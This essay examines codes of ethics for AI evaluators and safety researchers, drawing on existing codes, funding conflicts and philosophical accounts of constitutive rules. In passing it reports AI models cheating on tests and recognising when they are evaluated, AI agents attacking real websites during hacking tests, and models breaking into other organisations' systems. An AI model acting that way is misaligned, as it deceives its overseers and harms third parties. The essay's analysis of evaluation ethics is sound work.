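# Codes of ethics for AI evaluation and safety research: how their clauses follow from stated values

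## Codes of ethics and the people they would bind

A code of ethics is a published set of values and duties that members of an occupation accept as binding on their work. Medicine and engineering have had such codes for generations. The people who test AI systems and study their dangers mostly work without one, though several organisations have written documents that resemble one or have promised to write one.

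The codes would bind AI evaluators and safety researchers. An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system, or the safety practices of a developer (a company that builds such systems), and reports what it finds. A safety researcher is a person who studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it, whether inside or outside a developer.

### What evaluators and safety researchers do

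An evaluator typically gives a model questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. An evaluator may also examine the company's safety procedures without testing the model. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which requests it should refuse, and often mention them in a "system card", a report that accompanies the release.

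Safety research is broader than evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of what the field should work on, opens with risk assessment, where system evaluations come first, and then turns to how developers should specify, build and verify their systems. Evaluation is therefore partly a branch of safety research, and some people do both. For the purposes of a code, the two roles differ in what each person owes and to whom. An evaluator reports on a particular system, usually somebody else's, and other people rely on the report. A safety researcher may have no client and no named system, and may instead produce a training method or a demonstration that some safeguard fails. A duty to disclose one's funding suits both roles, but a duty to keep control of the final report when the company under test objects to it makes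 sense mainly for the evaluator.

### Who employs and pays them

AI developers employ both evaluators and safety researchers. Third-party evaluators are not part of the company whose system they test. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. The best known include Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), Apollo Research and Transluce, and most of them are nonprofits, as CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Governments also evaluate AI systems. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Safety researchers outside the developers work at universities, public institutes and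 nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI systems.

Evaluators get their funding from several sources, none clearly independent of the AI industry. They commonly sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. METR has disclosed that it gets access to unreleased models and free computing power, and that both give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. NPR adds that METR says it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees. Philanthropy pays for much of the rest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the twelve organisations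 in the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators. He traces many of them to donors from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in risks from AI, and points to staff who used to work for the companies. Bak-Coleman is a critic of the Forum, but people in the field concede part of his point. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies.

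### The pledges of September 2026

Many leading developers had already promised to support third-party evaluation when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* recounts these pledges. In 2026 outside testing became more urgent, and the proposed arrangements gave evaluators closer access. That year, AI agents attacked the websites of real businesses and governments during tests of the agents' hacking ability. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace of development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, quickly endorsed the idea. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator that works inside a developer with access close to that of senior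 staff.

Anthropic announced the first such partnership in the middle of the month, with Accenture, a consulting firm that already had a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), setting out terms it wanted every such arrangement to meet. California's governor signed two laws on evaluators the same month. On 29 September, President Trump presented a voluntary accord at the White House, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. They agreed, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

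Companies made all these promises. They cover who will let evaluators in, and very little about what the evaluators must do once inside. CNBC noted that funding, level of access and lines of reporting were all unsettled. Within weeks the gap had practical consequences for both company staff and evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees and said they had violated its policies on sensitive company information; two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. In November OpenAI named its first embedded assessors, including the company Goodfire (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

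### Codes, standards, contracts and laws

The documents that relate to this work have confusing titles, so it helps to check whom each one binds and what happens to someone who breaks it.

A code of ethics binds people as members of an occupation. Breaking it is misconduct, and the usual penalty is the loss of membership or of a credential. A code of conduct is usually narrower and governs how people treat one another at a meeting or in a community. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, has a code of ethics for the profession and a separate code of conduct for its events. ForHumanity, an American charity that designs audits of AI systems, has a *Code of Conduct* for the volunteers who help to draft its audit rules. It calls for collegial behaviour, and the charity's director or board may exclude a person who falls short. The titles are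 only a rough guide. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, deals with plagiarism and fraud in its code of conduct, while many other bodies would put them under ethics.

A technical standard describes how work is to be done, or the conditions under which it counts as sound. The best-practice document of the international network of institutes is guidance of this kind, as is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations. Bak-Coleman quotes one of AEF-1's conditions: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." This condition describes an evaluation and does not tell anyone what to do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed under AEF-1 that it had received four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, although the standard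 states that 20 or more are often necessary. The disclosure shows readers that the test was short, but AEF-1 does not address whether SecureBio should have declined the job, which is a question for a code of ethics.

A contract binds only its parties, and a court can enforce it. Contracts contain most of an evaluator's concrete obligations to a developer, including secrecy. An organisation can also use contracts to strengthen a code. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023), for example, describes licences that bar an auditing firm from selling a client both an audit and help preparing for it within the same 12 months.

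A law binds everyone within its scope, whether they agreed or not. The European Union's AI Code of Practice falls between a law and a code of ethics. Companies choose whether to sign it, but those that do must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The duty-bearer (the person or body that a clause obliges to act) is the developer. Evaluators must meet some requirements on expertise and confidentiality to be chosen, but the document is not a code for their occupation, as its name might suggest. Because signing is voluntary, NPR could also report that Europe recommends third-party evaluation without requiring it, though this may not be the reason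 it did so.

### The parts of a code

AAAI's code has a typical structure. AAAI addresses it to "all AI professionals" in a preamble that ranks the public good above other considerations. The code then lists twenty-five numbered principles, each with at least a paragraph of guidance, in four sections on general ethics, professional responsibilities, leadership, and compliance. AAAI also warns in the preamble that the code is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems and that several principles may apply to one case.

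A clause is one numbered provision of a code. Some clauses mainly state a value, as clause 1.3 does with honesty. Its guidance then calls for full disclosure of a system's limitations to the appropriate parties and forbids fabricated data and bribes. Other clauses impose a duty. Clause 2.5 bears most directly on evaluators because it calls for thorough evaluations of computer systems, including analysis of possible risks. Its guidance adds that a system whose future risks can't be reliably predicted should be reassessed frequently or not deployed. A few clauses grant permission. Clause 2.8 allows a professional, in exceptional circumstances, to break into a malicious system to disrupt it. Clause 4.2 sets out a procedure for breaches. A member who sees one should consider reporting it, AAAI's Executive Council or a committee may review the report, and penalties range up to expulsion.

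How strictly a clause binds people depends on its wording. Most of AAAI's principles use "should". ForHumanity, in its code for its auditors, uses "shall" and defines it as a requirement. It also tells auditors facing hard cases to stop, consider, inquire, act and reflect, and to write down the reasoning behind their decision.

### The codes that exist

No organisation appears to have adopted a code of ethics written specifically for AI evaluators and safety researchers together. The AAAI code covers nearly everyone in both occupations, because they fit its definition of an AI professional, but it applies the same rules to them as to programmers and teachers of computing. It has a general rule on being open about conflicts of interest, but none on who should pay for an evaluation or who decides whether the findings are published. AAAI can discipline only its own members.

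AAAI's Executive Council adopted that code in January 2019. It adapts the Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing. A task force had revised the ACM code in 2018 for computing professionals in general, and AAAI's version reflects that origin in a clause on the care leaders should take when they retire old software.

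The NeurIPS Code of Ethics is closer to the daily work of safety researchers. It applies to authors who submit papers and to members of the conference's committees, and it covers matters such as pay for human participants, consent for the use of personal data, foreseeable misuse and the disclosure of security flaws. The organisers may refuse to let an author present work that violates it. This sanction matters to academics, but it has no effect on an evaluator whose confidential report to a company never becomes a conference paper.

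The American Evaluation Association's Guiding Principles include integrity, respect for people and the common good, but its members mostly evaluate public programmes in fields such as education and health. Demetrikopoulos (2025), a former chair of one of the association's interest groups, was surprised to find no clear code for how evaluators should treat one another, and drafted one. Under her draft, an evaluator who learns of a colleague's methods while reviewing their work must keep those methods confidential and not take advantage of them. Such a clause would often apply in a field of a few dozen AI organisations, where reviewers and the people they review may later compete for the same access.

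ForHumanity's code is the closest thing to an adopted code for third-party AI evaluators. Bucheli's *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics* requires auditors who hold the charity's certificate to commit to the code and reaffirm that commitment every year. They have a contractual obligation to the company they audit and a higher obligation to the public. An auditor who fails to disclose a conflict of interest may lose the credential. However, their work differs from that of METR or SecureBio. ForHumanity's auditors check systems that process personal data against fixed criteria and find them compliant or non-compliant, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities often has no agreed pass mark.

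A second body of auditors, the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, was founded in 2023 by academics and heads of auditing firms. It planned a code of conduct, training and eventually certification, Semafor reported in *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). A central principle was that auditors should answer only to the public or a regulator, never to the company they audit. In the Civic Tech Field Guide's *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)*, the association now presents itself as the only global professional body for its field. It is unclear whether it has adopted the code.

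AEF-1 has more influence than any of these on frontier evaluators, who test the most advanced models. The Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, issued it on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as "a standard and checklist". METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters. AEF-1 covers the terms of an evaluation, above all independence and conflicts of interest, and applies only when an evaluator chooses to use it. Safety researchers who don't conduct evaluations have no reason to use it.

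The British government has promised a further code, which had not appeared by the end of September 2026. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in September 2025, assigned a voluntary professional code of ethics to a consortium that did not yet exist. The consortium started in June 2026 under BCS, the British professional institute for computing. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association techUK, lists the code among the tasks for the consortium's first year, so it would be due around the middle of 2027. Techuk's notice for a meeting on 28 September, *One year on* (2026), still described the work as "underway". According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the code is to cover behaviour, independence and accountability, probably with a public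 register of those who follow it. BCS puts the British assurance market at around 12,500 people, presumably few of whom test frontier models. The code is being written for assurance practitioners, so it would not cover safety researchers.

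## The goods that evaluation and safety research protect

The duties in a code of ethics for AI evaluators and safety researchers protect five goods: accurate public knowledge of what AI systems do, public safety, the safety of people affected by a test, the developer's legitimate secrets, and the trust that lets others act on a report. Losing each one harms different people, and protecting one can weaken another.

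### Who loses what

Most of the test results that developers publish come from their own staff. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study of 75 system cards, counted 519 evaluations and classed 68% as internal. Customers, investors and regulators act on these results. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, so they rely on public scores, incident reports and media coverage. If a finding is false, or a company withholds an unwelcome one, all three groups make decisions based on bad information.

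Evaluations can also fail to produce knowledge when everyone is honest. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. The evaluator then has to work out how a model that detects the test would behave outside it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes outside tests as useful for checking companies' claims but the science as too young to certify any system as safe.

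Public safety is a separate good, because a finding can be true and widely known while nobody acts on it. Users can also benefit from findings they never read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government institutes found safety problems before release and that the developers then addressed them. When an evaluator misses a danger or gives false reassurance, the people harmed include some who have never used the system and had no say in its release.

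Tests can themselves hurt people, as the 2026 attacks on real websites showed. The people at risk are bystanders, such as the owners and users of those sites, and volunteers who take part in studies. Some of the AI Security Institute's studies compare people using an AI system with people using ordinary tools such as internet search, and the institute has to choose tasks that are not actually harmful. It also notes that directly exploring a model's capacity for large-scale harm would be dangerous, so evaluators may test a safer proxy. This protects people during the test but makes the finding less certain, because evaluators then have to show that the proxy is a good one.

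Developers have legitimate commercial secrets, such as training methods, and legitimate security secrets. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to build chemical or biological weapons. Any leak of these secrets harms the company, and a leak of security secrets can also harm the public. An embarrassing result is neither kind of secret. Under Apollo Research's terms for its work inside OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a test may be useless once its questions have leaked.

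Trust matters because few readers can repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues argue that businesses and public agencies could rely on one shared assessment instead of each examining a model for itself. Without credible outside checks, careless developers can make the same claims as careful ones while spending less on precautions. Trust is valuable only when the evaluator deserves it, and a reader who believes a bad report may be worse off than one who has no report. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) adds the condition that failing an audit must have real consequences.

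### Internal and external goods

Evaluators also want things for themselves, including income, standing and interesting work. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates such rewards with a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult gives the child candy for playing, and more for winning. As long as candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if it will work. Later the child may come to value what chess itself offers, and then cheating would defeat the child's own purpose.

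Candy is an external good of chess, as are prestige, status and money for adult players, because people can always get them in other ways. People can get an internal good only by doing the practice, or one very like it, and doing it well. *Missing the point?* (2026), a short university commentary, gives a certain tactical awareness and strategic imagination as examples.

In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an extract from the book, MacIntyre defines a "practice" as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards achieve goods internal to the activity, and over time they extend both their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. Architecture is a practice, as are the enquiries of physics, chemistry and biology, but bricklaying is not. By analogy, running somebody else's benchmark from a script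 is probably not a practice, but working out what a new model can do probably is, since evaluators are still developing the standards for doing it well.

The internal good of evaluation is a correct finding about a model. A claim in a company's press release might be true, but it is a finding only if somebody has done the work that supports it. Safety research has similar internal goods, such as a sound demonstration that a safeguard fails. Access to unreleased models, fees, influence over policy and later jobs are external goods, because people can also get them in other ways. For example, they can get access by joining the developer, fees by consulting, and influence by lobbying.

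External goods can take priority over the finding because other people control them. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that would risk their access to future models. The pressure can also affect which jobs evaluators accept. NPR reported that SecureBio went ahead with its short test of OpenAI's Astra and reduced the scope of the assessment. The finding was narrower than it might have been, though that is no reason to suspect it was false.

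Better evidence of crowding out comes from financial auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites research in which auditors did worse audits for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. It also cites a study that found no such effect on the quality of experts' reports to takeover targets. Nobody appears to have measured the effect among AI evaluators.

According to Keith Breen, in a passage collected in *On MacIntyre*, MacIntyre held that external goods "genuinely are goods" and that every practice needs them to survive. Institutions supply these goods, such as rent money for a chess club or salaries for evaluators. But in a passage that ProPEL Matters (2015) quotes, MacIntyre warns that an institution's pursuit of money and power always threatens the practice it houses. He thought practices could resist this threat only if their members were just, courageous and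 truthful.

Access is a harder case than candy because an evaluator needs it to produce the finding. A code could reasonably require an evaluator to give up a fee. But giving up access may mean that the public learns nothing about the model, and an evaluator who accepts poor terms can honestly argue that some knowledge is better than none. The distinction does not settle that argument, but a code can include the question of whether the evaluator would still have accepted the terms if the finding were the only reward.

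Public safety fits neither category well. The public can be safe without any evaluation, for instance if a company never releases a dangerous model, but safety is hardly a reward that evaluators receive. Whether it still belongs to the practice depends on whether it is a constitutive aim, a goal that an activity must have to count as that activity.

### Why readers cannot check the work

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, used the term "credence goods" for services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. The term extended an older classification, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate with clothes, which shoppers can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. But a driver whose car now runs after a repair may never learn whether it needed the new part,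 and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that this doubt remains after the customer pays the bill.

Dave and colleagues apply the term to AI capabilities, which consumers cannot assess directly and for which scores serve as proxies. The term also fits the evaluation itself. Suppose a report finds that a model gives no meaningful help with building a biological weapon, and a year passes without an attack. Readers cannot tell from this whether the test was excellent or careless. Even if it was careless, there might have been no attack because nobody tried or because the safeguards worked.

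A code of ethics matters most for reassuring findings, because they are harder to check than alarming ones. If an evaluator reports a way around a safeguard, the developer can repeat the steps and see whether they work. The developer has no comparable check for a report that the evaluator searched and found nothing, because the report's value depends on how hard the evaluator looked.

Evaluation also differs from medicine and car repair in that the client often knows more than the expert. A developer that hires an evaluator has usually trained the model and run most of the tests itself. The outside reader of the report depends on the evaluator's knowledge as a driver depends on a mechanic's, but did not choose the evaluator and may have no contract with anyone involved.

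The payer, the user of the report and the people it protects are often three different parties. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance. The developer pays the auditor, and officials and business customers may rely on the result, but most of the people at risk from a catastrophe neither pay for the audit nor use it. With philanthropic funding, a donor pays instead of the developer, but the other two parties are the same.

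A payer who is not the main beneficiary may buy too little checking. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) shows this in a mathematical model of a neighbouring market, where an insurer covers service providers certified as having kept the human skills to manage without AI. An audit of precision $q$ costs $c_m q^2/2$, so each gain in precision costs more than the last. If the insurer charges a whole class of providers the same rate, a more precise audit removes a cross-subsidy that the insurer was collecting. If the insurer prices each provider on its own record, the audit leaves its margin on certified business unchanged and still costs money. Either way an insurer acting alone buys no audit at all:

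$$0 = q_P < q_J \leq q_S$$

Here $q_P$ is the precision the insurer would choose, $q_J$ is the precision that would be best for insurer and provider together, and $q_S$ is the best precision once clients' interests count as well. Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural buyers of audits because they have strong financial reasons to measure risk accurately. But the model gives a reason not to assume that whoever carries a financial risk will pay for enough checking, though it depends on its pricing rules and does not show that real insurers would refuse to buy audits.

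### Which harms should come first

People who agree that evaluators should protect the public still disagree about which harms matter most. One group puts catastrophic risks first, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or the loss of human control over AI systems. Their argument rests on scale and timing. Brundage and colleagues observe that serious oversight of other industries often began only after a major disaster, and argue that avoiding the greatest risks from AI takes more foresight. Illinois' SB 315 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

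Others give more weight to harms that already occur. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people meet AI through the banks, social media platforms and news organisations that deploy it rather than the laboratories that build it. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that legal protections for researchers should explicitly cover work on bias, discrimination and toxic output. These harms have identifiable victims, and an evaluator can often measure them directly in real decisions. European law deals with both groups' concerns. According to Fortune (2026), the AI Code of Practice covers systemic risks, while the AI Act itself has rules for AI used in lending, social benefits and medical care.

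A third ranking puts national security first. The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, argued in 2024 that state evaluators can use information and expertise that others lack to assess national security risks. Its priorities in 2024 included weapons and hacking, but also manipulation of people's beliefs and the soundness of AI advice. Putting national security first protects citizens from real threats, but it favours one country's interests and tends to keep findings secret, which limits public knowledge.

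Evaluators rank harms whenever they choose what to test, even if they never state the ranking. Dave and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated market of six developers, one evaluator and 51 groups of consumers over 40 rounds. On average, reasoning and coding counted for more in the benchmarks than in consumers' needs. Communication counted for too little early in a run, and safety for too little late in it. The researchers measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best matched the test. Keeping the test questions private narrowed this gap on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. The simulation assumed a mismatch between benchmarks and needs, so it provides little evidence of how large the mismatch is in reality. It does suggest that a test can be well protected against cheating and still measure the wrong things.

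### The charge of partisan values

The argument over priorities became political in September 2026, after Anthropic asked METR to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. A Blaze Media opinion piece, *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), objected that METR has roots in effective altruism, which it described as putting the "global good" above individual people and communities. It pointed to former housemates, a marriage and staff from the University of Oxford. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that some White House officials and some AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

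The critics object to conflicts of interest and to values, and the published replies mostly address the conflicts. METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier developers. One lead investigator of an earlier OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, but METR said he joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluate models. These replies do not address the complaint that METR cares about the wrong harms.

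The evidence that evaluators' values bias their findings is weak. Evaluators who believe catastrophe matters most will choose their tests accordingly, but that belief need not affect the results, and the opinion piece identifies no finding that METR got wrong. Researchers who worry about catastrophe also report good news. For example, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

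The complaint is more plausible when it is about which topics get studied. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the money for third-party evaluation comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. For example, Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism. If a few donors support much of the field, harms they consider a low priority may get few tests. This is a reason to look for gaps in coverage, though concentrated funding alone does not prove they exist.

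Replacing these evaluators would bring in other priorities. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that Curi mentions among the firms already evaluating AI, has its own clients and concerns, as does a government agency. A code that made preventing catastrophe its highest value would exclude many people who test for discrimination and would support the charge of partisanship. A more widely acceptable code would state goods that people can share even if they rank them differently, and would require each evaluator to say which harms it looked for and who chose them. Readers could then see that a report on biological weapons does not clear a system of bias. The code would not help an evaluator with four days and time for only one test decide which harm matters more.

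| Good | Who depends on it | Typical threats |
|---|---|---|
| True public knowledge of what AI systems do | Customers, regulators, investors, other researchers | Withheld or softened findings; too little time; models that recognise tests |
| Public safety | Everyone exposed to a system, including people who never use it | Missed dangers; false reassurance; findings that nobody acts on |
| Safety of people touched by a test | Study volunteers; owners and users of outside systems | Tests that reach real targets; harmful study tasks |
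| The developer's legitimate secrets | The developer; the public, where a leak would help attackers | Careless handling; publication of dangerous detail; secrecy claims that cover mere embarrassment |
| Trust that lets others act on a report | Readers who cannot repeat the work; honest evaluators and careful developers | Dependence on the developer for access or fees; undisclosed ties; a hidden ranking of harms |

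## How a stated goal becomes part of the practice

People who test AI systems have many goals. One evaluator may want to slow down a reckless company, while another wants the contract to test its next model. Either could drop that goal and keep evaluating, and any duty that rested on it would lapse. It is harder to see how someone could stop trying to find out what the model does and still be evaluating it. If finding this out is a constitutive aim of evaluation, meaning part of what makes the work evaluation, then the duties that follow from it apply to everyone who does the work, whatever else they want.

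### Rules that create an activity

*Two Concepts of Rules*, by the political philosopher John Rawls (1955), is a standard source for the idea that rules can create an activity. In this defence of utilitarianism, which judges conduct by its consequences for everyone's welfare, Rawls contrasted two ways of thinking about rules. On the "summary" view, a rule records how people decided similar cases in the past. For example, someone who has decided several times not to tell fatally ill people what is wrong with them might turn this into a rule. The illness, the question and the answer all exist without the rule, and anyone may set the rule aside when a case looks different.

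On the "practice" view, the rules come before the cases. Anyone can throw a ball or swing a piece of wood, but nobody can steal a base outside a game of baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood what he is doing, though he can argue that baseball should have different rules. Rawls thought promises work the same way. People make promises so that others can plan, and in doing so they give up the freedom to decide later, on the merits, whether to keep them. Someone who breaks a promise may be able to plead that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences, but not simply that breaking it was best overall.

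Rawls also imagined an institution called "telishment", in which officials may convict an innocent man if they believe this will stop a wave of crime. He pointed out that people could never tell whether a convicted man had been punished or telished, and that nothing would reliably check the officials' power. The same argument applies if evaluators are generally allowed to exaggerate a danger when they think alarm would do good, or to play it down when they fear a panic. Any single misstatement might look justified, but readers who knew of the policy could not treat any report as a finding, so even well-meant misstatements would stop having their intended effect.

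Searle (2018) restates a distinction he first drew in the 1950s between regulative and constitutive rules. Regulative rules govern something people would do anyway, as the rule about driving on the right governs driving. Constitutive rules create the activity they govern, and typically have the form "x counts as y in context c". In chess, for example, moving one square counts as a legal move for a king but not for a knight. A set of constitutive rules can also contain regulative ones. Searle's example is the American constitution, which creates a government and then, in the First Amendment, limits what it may do.

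A code for evaluators would probably also mix regulative and constitutive rules. A clause requiring evaluators to disclose their funding is regulative, because they would have funding with or without the clause. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is closer to a constitutive rule where it sets conditions for work to count as independent evaluation under the standard.

Searle adds that people can stack such rules. Speaking certain words counts as making a promise, some promises count as taking on a legal obligation, and some of those obligations count as getting married. Similarly, signing a form could count as joining an association of evaluators, and joining could count as accepting its code. These duties give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want.

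Testing a model is more like throwing a ball than stealing a base, because anyone can put questions to a model and record the answers without belonging to a profession. Rawls suspected that practices define relatively few of the actions of moral life, and thought his account fitted legal arguments better than moral ones. Constitutive rules also differ from constitutive aims, since a player can make legal chess moves without trying to win. According to Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, a constitutive aim of action both makes an event an action and supplies a standard for assessing it. To play the same role in evaluation, the aim of finding out would have to distinguish evaluations from other things and good evaluations from bad ones.

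### Sham evaluations and bad evaluations

Suppose a developer and a testing firm agree on a conclusion, and the firm then runs tests until it gets numbers that support it. On a strict reading of the constitutive aim, this is not an evaluation, because the result could not have come out differently and so nobody found anything out. On a weaker reading, it is a terrible evaluation.

Much of the debate over these readings concerns the philosopher Christine Korsgaard and her example of a house. She holds that a house is something organised to serve as a habitable shelter, as Silverstein (2016) explains in *Teleology and Normativity*. A house should have a roof because without one it gives no shelter, and it should give shelter because that is what a house is. The explanation ends there. The same holds for the builder. According to *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*,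 her view is that nobody can try to build a house without trying to build a structure that can provide shelter. An evaluator could likewise explain that a test needs difficult cases because easy ones would reveal little about the model. A client who then asked why the test should reveal anything would have misunderstood what a test is.

Silverstein objects that this makes bad houses impossible. If giving shelter makes something a house and also makes it a good one, then a structure that gives no shelter is not a house at all, so it cannot be a bad one. Aristotle accepted the parallel conclusion that a blind man's eye is an eye in name only. The philosopher Peter Railton called dismissing offenders in this way "xenophobia, not criticism". This is a practical problem for a code, because a firm that rigged a test could tell a disciplinary committee that, by the committee's own definition, it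 had conducted no evaluation and so could not have broken the rules for evaluations.

Korsgaard answers that membership comes in degrees, so a bad action is less fully an action than a good one. Silverstein replies that the charge then gets weaker as the conduct gets worse. Another option is to set a minimum for membership. Lindeman (2017), in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*, quotes Korsgaard's remark that an out-of-date encyclopedia is a poor encyclopedia, while a sufficiently outdated one is only a compendium of old opinions. Lindeman doubts that every kind of thing has such a minimum. A very bad spouse, for example, is still a spouse. The same seems true of evaluators. A firm that has taken the title and signed the contract holds the role however badly it behaves, which is why an association can discipline it.

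Silverstein considers defining a thing by what it is for, which allows for failure, though he doubts that this can explain on its own why anyone has reason to meet the standard. A house might be something that is for giving shelter, where the builder's intentions help to settle what it is for, and a house that leaks would still be a house. On this model, an evaluation would be testing that someone offers to others as a way of finding out what a system does. The rigged test then falls under the code because the firm presented it as a way of finding out what the system does, and it violates the code because the firm rigged it.

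The strict reading supports only a few duties, but they allow no exceptions. An evaluator must not fix the result in advance, let the client choose the conclusion, or report a result other than the one the test produced. A predetermined result is not a finding, even if the fee is large or the cause is good. The strict reading also forbids calling marketing an evaluation.

Duties that people can meet to different degrees need the weaker reading. Examples are being competent, allowing enough time, checking whether the model recognised the test, and saying frankly what the test could not show. SecureBio's four-day test of OpenAI's Astra was an evaluation on both readings, but only the weaker one gives grounds for objecting that it was too short. Conflicts of interest also need the weaker reading. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer may still report the truth, so the strict reading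 does not rule out the arrangement. The weaker reading can count against it because the shares make distorted judgement more likely.

No duty to protect bystanders, keep a developer's secrets or put public safety first follows from either reading. A criminal gang could commission a careful test of which model writes the best malware, and the result might be an excellent evaluation. Public safety is therefore not a constitutive aim of evaluation, and a code needs another reason to include it. It is more plausibly a constitutive aim of safety research. Someone who studies how to make systems more dangerous, with no interest in preventing harm, is not doing safety research, even if the experiments look the same. But the aim of preventing harm does not by itself determine how much danger an experiment may create.

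### Preambles, oaths and charters

The simplest way to make a goal part of a practice is to define the practice by that goal in a preamble. A code could define "evaluation" as testing done to find out what a system does, and state that work with a predetermined result does not qualify. Readers and disciplinary committees would then share a definition. The preamble of the AAAI code instead sets a priority for the occupation by ranking the public good above other considerations. This priority does not define the occupation, because a programmer who ignores the public good is still a programmer.

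Definitions are easy to write, which is also their weakness. A code's drafters could define a "genuine" evaluator as one who shares their own ranking of harms, and so exclude everyone else without arguing against them. A definition also has no effect until people use it. Rawls remarks that "Blue-prints for a practice do not make a practice", and the code that BCS's consortium has promised for British assurance workers will be a blueprint until some of them follow it.

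An oath or a signed undertaking, such as the one ForHumanity requires of its certified auditors, binds a person directly. On Rawls's account, an evaluator who has promised to report truthfully cannot later decide to lie because lying seems better on the whole. The duty also stays with the person when they change employers, which matters because people in this field move between developers and evaluators. But it binds only those who made the promise, and a promise to "serve humanity" is too vague for anyone to show that a particular evaluator broke it.

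An organisation can also put the goal into the legal document that creates it. Delaware, for example, requires a public benefit corporation to name a specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. Nonprofit evaluators in the United States face a similar constraint, because a state attorney general can act against a charity that abandons its stated purposes.

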